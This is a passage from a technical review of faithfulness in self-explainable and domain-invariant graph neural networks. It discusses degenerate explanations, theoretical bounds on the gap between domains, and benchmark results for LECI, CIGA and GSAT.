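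On Spurious-Motif with a bias of 0.9, this raised the recovery of a GIN-based GSAT from 72.0 to 80.5, but its accuracy stayed at about 44% and hardly changed at the two lower levels of bias either. Accuracy improved more with another type of GNN, though it varied widely between runs. Too many rounds could make performance worse. The method clearly makes the motif stand out in the scores, but with a GIN it doesn't seem to make the classifier better at using the motif.

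### False explanations that repeat

The colour example shows that an explanation can be self-consistent and still be false. The extractor displays the green node unless blue nodes outnumber red ones. When the green node is fed back alone, there are no blue or red nodes, so the extractor selects green again.

Under the tie rule, the extractor should display a green node, but the input now contains only the violet node. If the extractor has to display at least one node, it can only display the violet one. Any one-node explanation passes under that requirement for the same reason, so the smallest codes are the easiest to repeat.

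Retraining with different seeds could expose some of these codes. Green and violet are interchangeable, so the class each colour stands for may change from one seed to another. If both assignments are equally likely, the chance that five networks all use the same one is 1 in 16. An auditor who sees two networks display different colours for the same graph has good reason to be suspicious, but averaging the networks' scores would hide the difference. Retraining may not expose a code that was planted deliberately, because the provider can plant the same one every time.

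### Too large or too small

The whole molecule and the single green node both pass the self-consistency test, although they are opposite extremes in size. Weak size constraints leave redundant edges in the explanation, while strong ones favour a subgraph just large enough to signal the label. Azzolin and colleagues obtained degenerate explanations from ordinary training by using strong constraints.

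A moderate penalty can work well when the label depends on a motif, because the smallest subgraph that gets the right label is usually informative. For counting tasks, there may be no moderate penalty that works well. In the colour example's graph with 60 blue and 40 red nodes, a penalty that removes surplus nodes also rewards the extractor for dropping 40 of the 41 blue nodes that determine the label, if the classifier can still predict the label without them.

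Developers can't rely on accuracy to set the strength of the penalty. The setting with the best accuracy tends to have too weak a penalty. On BA-2Motifs, a drop in accuracy was a useful warning as the penalty rose, but a network that encodes its answers in its explanations can shrink them without losing accuracy. Anyone who tightens the penalty to remove redundant edges should therefore retest the explanations at each setting with partial deletions of the complement, as EST does, because accuracy and self-consistency could both stay perfect even if the explanation only encodes the answer.

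## Does an invariant subgraph make the prediction invariant?

In *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, Azzolin and colleagues prove that a GNN can select exactly the invariant subgraph and still change its prediction with the domain, unless that subgraph is also sufficient. Researchers who build domain-invariant GNNs, by contrast, expect a network that selects the right subgraph to predict correctly in every domain.

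### The right motif and the wrong label

Suppose every training graph in a simplified Motif2 has a motif, either a house or a five-node cycle, attached to a base, which is a 16-node ladder. The extractor gives each motif edge a score of 1 and each base edge a score of 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the network displays exactly the motif. But the classifier receives every edge, weighted by its score. Suppose it adds up these scores.

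A ladder of 16 nodes has 22 edges, which add 2.2 to the total. Ignoring the edge that joins motif and base, a house then totals 8.2 and a cycle 7.2, so a cut-off of 7.7 separates the classes. In the new domain, the base is a Dorogovtsev-Mendes graph of 16 nodes, whose 29 edges add 2.9. A cycle on this base totals 7.9, so the classifier misclassifies it as a house, although the extractor found the whole cycle and nothing else.

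Proposition 5 in the paper covers all such cases, and its proof is by contradiction. Suppose the selected subgraph is exactly the invariant one, $R^*$, and the prediction is domain-invariant. Everything outside $R^*$ varies with the domain, so the prediction can't depend on any of it. But if the explanation isn't strictly sufficient, then by definition some change outside it alters the output, which is a contradiction.

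The argument works only if a new domain could bring the change that alters the output. Attaching a crane motif to the base might change the prediction, but that is weak evidence about domains in which every graph has one motif. Sufficiency therefore has to be judged against the changes expected between domains.

The proposition is also mainly about leaks, because an extractor that is right everywhere can fail to give an invariant prediction only if the classifier receives more than the user sees. In the example, if the scores for the base were exactly 0, the cycle would total 5 on any base.

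### A bound on the gap between domains

Real extractors make mistakes, and real explanations are sufficient only to a degree. Theorem 1 in the same paper extends the argument to these cases. Let $p(y \mid G)$ be the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The theorem limits how far its average can differ between the training domains and a new one:

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[p(y \mid G)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[p(y \mid G)]\,\right| \le \mathbb{E}_{R^*}\left[k_1(\lambda_{\text{topo}} + \lambda'_{\text{topo}}) + k_2(\lambda_{\text{feat}} + \lambda'_{\text{feat}}) + \lambda_{\text{suff}} + \lambda'_{\text{suff}}\right]$$

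Unprimed terms refer to the training domains, and primed terms refer to the new domain. The average on the right is taken over the possible invariant subgraphs.

- $\lambda_{\text{topo}}$ is the average distance between the structure that the extractor selects and the structure of $R^*$.
- $\lambda_{\text{feat}}$ is the same distance for node features. It is above zero if, for example, the right patches of a digit still carry a misleading colour.
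- $\lambda_{\text{suff}}$ is the average sufficiency score Suf, with the change in probability as the divergence.
- $k_1$ and $k_2$ limit how much the probability can change for each unit of change in structure or features.

Suppose one wrong edge can move the probability by at most 0.05. On average, the extractor gets one edge wrong on familiar graphs and three on new ones, and the features are all correct. Changing the complement moves the probability by 0.02 on familiar graphs and 0.10 on new ones. The bound is then 0.05 × (1 + 3) + (0.02 + 0.10) = 0.32. If the network gives the correct label an average probability of 0.90 in training, that average must be at least 0.58 in the new domain.

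The proof compares two graphs, one from each domain, that contain the same $R^*$. It goes from the familiar graph to its explanation, then to $R^*$, then to the new graph's explanation, and finally to the new graph. Sufficiency limits how much the probability changes between a graph and its explanation, and the size of the extractor's errors limits how much it changes between an explanation and $R^*$. The total change is at most the sum of the changes at each step.

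Azzolin and colleagues' two main assumptions are that an invariant subgraph exists, with the same relation to the label in both domains, and that the network is Lipschitz, meaning that finite values of $k_1$ and $k_2$ exist. For changes to the graph's structure, the Lipschitz condition is easy to meet but may not help much. If deleting one edge can move the probability from 0 to 1, then $k_1$ is 1, and a single wrong edge raises the bound to 1, which any two probabilities satisfy.

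The last step of the proof also requires both domains to contain the same mix of invariant subgraphs. Suppose a network gives houses a probability of 0.95 and cranes 0.75, whatever the base. The average probability is 0.85 if half the training graphs are houses, but 0.79 if only a fifth of the new graphs are houses. The gap is 0.06, although the extractor makes no errors and the explanations are perfectly sufficient. The motif benchmarks probably nearly meet this condition, but a new collection of molecules may not.

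Azzolin and colleagues summarize the result on their conference slides by saying that a network that fits the familiar data well will also fit the new data well if its explanation is both invariant and faithful. This is a fair reading of an upper bound, as long as the errors are small. But a large bound doesn't imply a large gap between domains, so a network with poor sufficiency may still do well in a new domain. A network that guesses in both domains has a gap of zero, so a small gap isn't a sign of quality either. The theorem also compares averages, which can stay the same while many individual predictions change.

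Necessity doesn't appear in the bound, because the proof never alters the explanation. Azzolin and colleagues say that it still matters for making the invariant subgraph non-trivial. Presenting the whole graph as the explanation makes $\lambda_{\text{suff}}$ zero. On motif data, the structure term would penalise this choice, because the whole graph is far from $R^*$. On real molecules, nobody knows $R^*$, so nobody can compute that term, and a necessity score is the only available check against an explanation that covers the whole graph.

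The feature term gets less attention than the others. Azzolin and colleagues list 13 designs and find that only LECI and LRI are designed to make the selected features invariant as well as the selected structure. They couldn't measure this term in their own experiments, because the benchmarks don't record which features are invariant.

### The correlation study

To test whether the theorem describes real networks, Azzolin and colleagues trained LECI, CIGA and GSAT on Motif2, Motif-Basis and Motif-Size. All three datasets use the same motifs, but in Motif-Basis the new base is a simple path, and in Motif-Size the bases grow to as much as seven times their original size. For each of the nine combinations of method and dataset, they added up faithfulness and overlap with the true motif across the familiar and new domains, then compared the total with the gap in average likelihood.

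The correlation was −0.83 (p = 0.01), so networks with higher totals tended to have smaller gaps. With accuracy in place of likelihood, it was −0.74 (p = 0.02). Both estimates are imprecise because they rest on only nine points. The usual approximation gives 95% intervals of about −0.96 to −0.37 for likelihood and −0.94 to −0.15 for accuracy. These intervals are probably too narrow, because the nine points come from only three designs and three closely related datasets.

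The total also mixes faithfulness with plausibility, so the correlation can't show how much faithfulness contributes. A plot in the appendix shows that CIGA's selections tended to match the motif better than GSAT's but were less sufficient, and that the two networks' likelihoods shifted by similar amounts. Only LECI had a clearly small gap, on Motif2 and Motif-Basis, where it was best on both measures. Those two points may account for much of the correlation.

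The paper's tables allow a rough check of sufficiency alone. The figures below are percentages for new bases, with sufficiency normalised so that higher is better.

| Network | Motif2, accuracy | Motif2, sufficiency | Motif-Size, accuracy | Motif-Size, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LECI | 85 | 83 | 41 | 81 |
| GSAT | 75 | 76 | 51 | 73 |
| CIGA | 46 | 85 | 43 | 55 |

LECI was almost equally sufficient on Motif2 and Motif-Size, but its accuracy on Motif-Size was less than half that on Motif2. This is consistent with the theorem, because an extractor that selects the wrong edges can produce a large gap by itself. A model with a good sufficiency score therefore still needs to be tested in the new domain.

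### Closing the leaks in domain-invariant networks

If leaks carry domain-dependent information into the prediction, closing them should help in new domains. Azzolin and colleagues tested this by adding to each network whichever of these remedies it lacked: hard scores, a readout restricted to the explanation, raw input features and no virtual node. They used Motif2, the coloured digits, SST2 with longer test sentences, and LBAPcore, a collection of molecules from laboratory tests. Its training set comes from the 311 largest tests and its final test set from the 314 smallest. Each cell gives accuracy in the new domain, then the combined faithfulness score, averaged over five training runs.

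| Network | Motif2 | Coloured digits | LBAPcore | SST2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LECI | 85 / 58 | 26 / 48 | 71 / 43 | 83 / 26 |
| LECI, restricted readout | 86 / 59 | 58 / 58 | 71 / 46 | 82 / 13 |
| LECI, hard scores | 86 / 57 | 34 / 57 | 72 / 24 | 83 / 18 |
| LECI, all remedies | 79 / 55 | 75 / 61 | 59 / 21 | 81 / 16 |
| CIGA | 46 / 38 | 23 / 36 | 69 / 33 | 76 / 18 |
| CIGA, restricted readout | 45 / 54 | 23 / 43 | 59 / 9 | 74 / 16 |
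| CIGA, raw features | 53 / 49 | 13 / 49 | 49 / 3 | 55 / 9 |
| CIGA, all remedies | 47 / 39 | 23 / 50 | 66 / 23 | 76 / 15 |
| GSAT | 75 / 58 | 25 / 48 | 70 / 40 | 79 / 22 |
| GSAT, restricted readout | 59 / 60 | 30 / 48 | 67 / 32 | 81 / 23 |
| GSAT, hard scores | 86 / 42 | 14 / 44 | 71 / 28 | 80 / 17 |
| GSAT, all remedies | 64 / 47 | 17 / 51 | 70 / 38 | 80 / 17 |

The clearest success was LECI on the digits, where accuracy rose from 26% to 75% and faithfulness from 48 to 61. Restricting the readout alone raised accuracy to 58%, and removing the virtual node alone raised it to 46%. The accuracy gain is far larger than the variation between runs, which was 10 points before the change and 6 after it. But the starting accuracy was unusually low. Gui and colleagues, who designed LECI, reported 51.8% on digits with a new colour, so careful tuning might have achieved part of the gain without changing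 the design.

The other two networks didn't benefit in the same way. All the remedies together raised CIGA's faithfulness on the digits from 36 to 50, but its accuracy stayed at 23%. GSAT's faithfulness rose slightly while its accuracy fell from 25% to 17%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. Azzolin and colleagues attribute such drops to the classifier being forced to rely on an explanation that isn't plausible enough. This fits the theorem, which requires the selection to be right as well as sufficient.

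On Motif2, accuracy and faithfulness sometimes moved in opposite directions, and the most accurate version of GSAT was one of the least faithful. Hard scores raised GSAT's accuracy from 75% to 86% but lowered its faithfulness from 58 to 42. The restricted readout cut its accuracy to 59% and left its faithfulness about the same.

### Datasets without a small invariant subgraph

On LBAPcore and SST2, combining all the remedies lowered faithfulness in all six cases. Accuracy was less affected, falling from 71% to 59% for LECI on LBAPcore but changing by three points or less in the other cases. Some single remedies reduced accuracy more. For example, using raw features in CIGA lowered it by about 20 points on each dataset.

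Azzolin and colleagues suggest that these datasets may have no small invariant subgraph to find. They trained a plain GIN, with no method for handling new domains, and compared it with LECI and GSAT. On new domains, the GIN scored 69.7 on LBAPcore and 79.7 on SST2, compared with 71 and 83 for LECI and 70 and 79 for GSAT. On familiar data, all three scored 91 or 92 on both datasets. Selecting a subgraph therefore improved the scores very little. Histograms from one training run show that LECI and GSAT gave nearly the same score to every edge, which makes them behave much like an ordinary GNN.

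Near-constant scores would also explain much of the low faithfulness. If edges score about the same, the test selects the top-scoring ones almost arbitrarily, and the edges it leaves out matter about as much as those it includes.

SST2 has a further problem. Its word features come from a language model similar to BERT, which computes each word's vector from the whole sentence, so the vector for "film" in a hostile review already reflects the hostility. Deleting the other words from the graph doesn't remove what they contributed to that vector. An explanation made of a few words can therefore be sufficient for the network without showing the reader which words set the tone.

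The comparison with the GIN suggests that no invariant subgraph exists, but it doesn't prove this, because the selection methods may have failed to find one. DIR and CIGA did worse than ordinary training in Gui and colleagues' experiments on motifs with new bases, even though an invariant subgraph certainly exists there. On LBAPcore, the drop from 92 on familiar molecules to 70 on new ones suggests that all three networks relied on something that doesn't carry over. It is an open question whether a better method could replace it with a stable fragment.

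If part of the reason for a label isn't a subgraph, a network could represent that part in another form, as dual-channel GNNs do. Azzolin and colleagues measured the effect on faithfulness in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*. On TopoFeature, where the rule about red nodes suits the linear channel, faithfulness improved considerably, by almost a factor of ten at some settings. On planted motifs, where the linear channel has nothing to contribute, they expected and found no real change. They attribute the gains to giving each part of the task to the channel that handles it best.

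### Is accuracy in new domains enough?

Many researchers who train for invariance could reply that faithfulness was never their goal. *Pruning Spurious Subgraphs for Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization* aims to learn stable features that carry over to new domains. In *Learning Invariant Graph Representations Through Redundant Information*, Halder, Dissanayake and Dutta (2025) observe that learned representations often retain spurious components. They address this with a training objective based on redundant information, which is the information about the label that the invariant and spurious subgraphs share. They too judge the result by how well it generalises. On this view, a leak matters only if it reduces accuracy, and GSAT with hard scores on Motif2 is a better network than the original.

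This is a good reply for someone who needs only predictions, but test accuracy covers only the domains in the test set. SST2, for example, tests networks on longer sentences, and a network that passes could still depend on the vocabulary of film reviews. A sufficiency test can check for such dependence before there is labelled data from the next domain, although it can't measure how much accuracy the network will lose as a result.

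The reply fails when the network is also meant to explain its predictions, as Wu and colleagues intended with DIR, because a prediction can be right in every domain while the explanation is false. For example, the network that displays a green or violet node would still count red and blue nodes correctly if a new domain connected them differently. In their later work on degenerate explanations, Azzolin and colleagues note that their second theorem also applies here, so the training loss may favour a smaller, uninformative subgraph over the invariant one.

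Some work on invariance uses "sufficient" and "necessary" to describe how a feature relates to the label rather than to the network's prediction. In an example from *Unifying Invariant and Variant Features for Graph Out-of-Distribution* (2024), a fragment that occurs only in houses, but not in every house, is sufficient for the label but not necessary. Another fragment occurs in every house but also in grids, so it is necessary but not sufficient. The paper's measure combines the chance that adding a feature would produce the label with the chance that removing it would take the label away. *Unifying Invariance and Spuriousity for Graph Out-of-Distribution* (2024) trains a separate extractor for each property and balances the two. A subgraph could score perfectly for both properties even if the classifier relied on something else.

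Direct tests of whether the network relies on its selection are still rare for these designs. In one, from the 2026 study of degenerate explanations, the extension sufficiency test rejected about half of DIR's explanations on SST2P, whose test set contains unfamiliar sentences. Azzolin and colleagues had cut the share of words that DIR keeps from 60% to 10%. This lowered accuracy only from 84.3% to 82.5%, although mostly punctuation and stop words remained in the examples they showed. A stop word's vector may carry the sentiment of the whole sentence, which complicates the result. Even so, accuracy alone would not have shown that the explanations had become almost useless to a reader.
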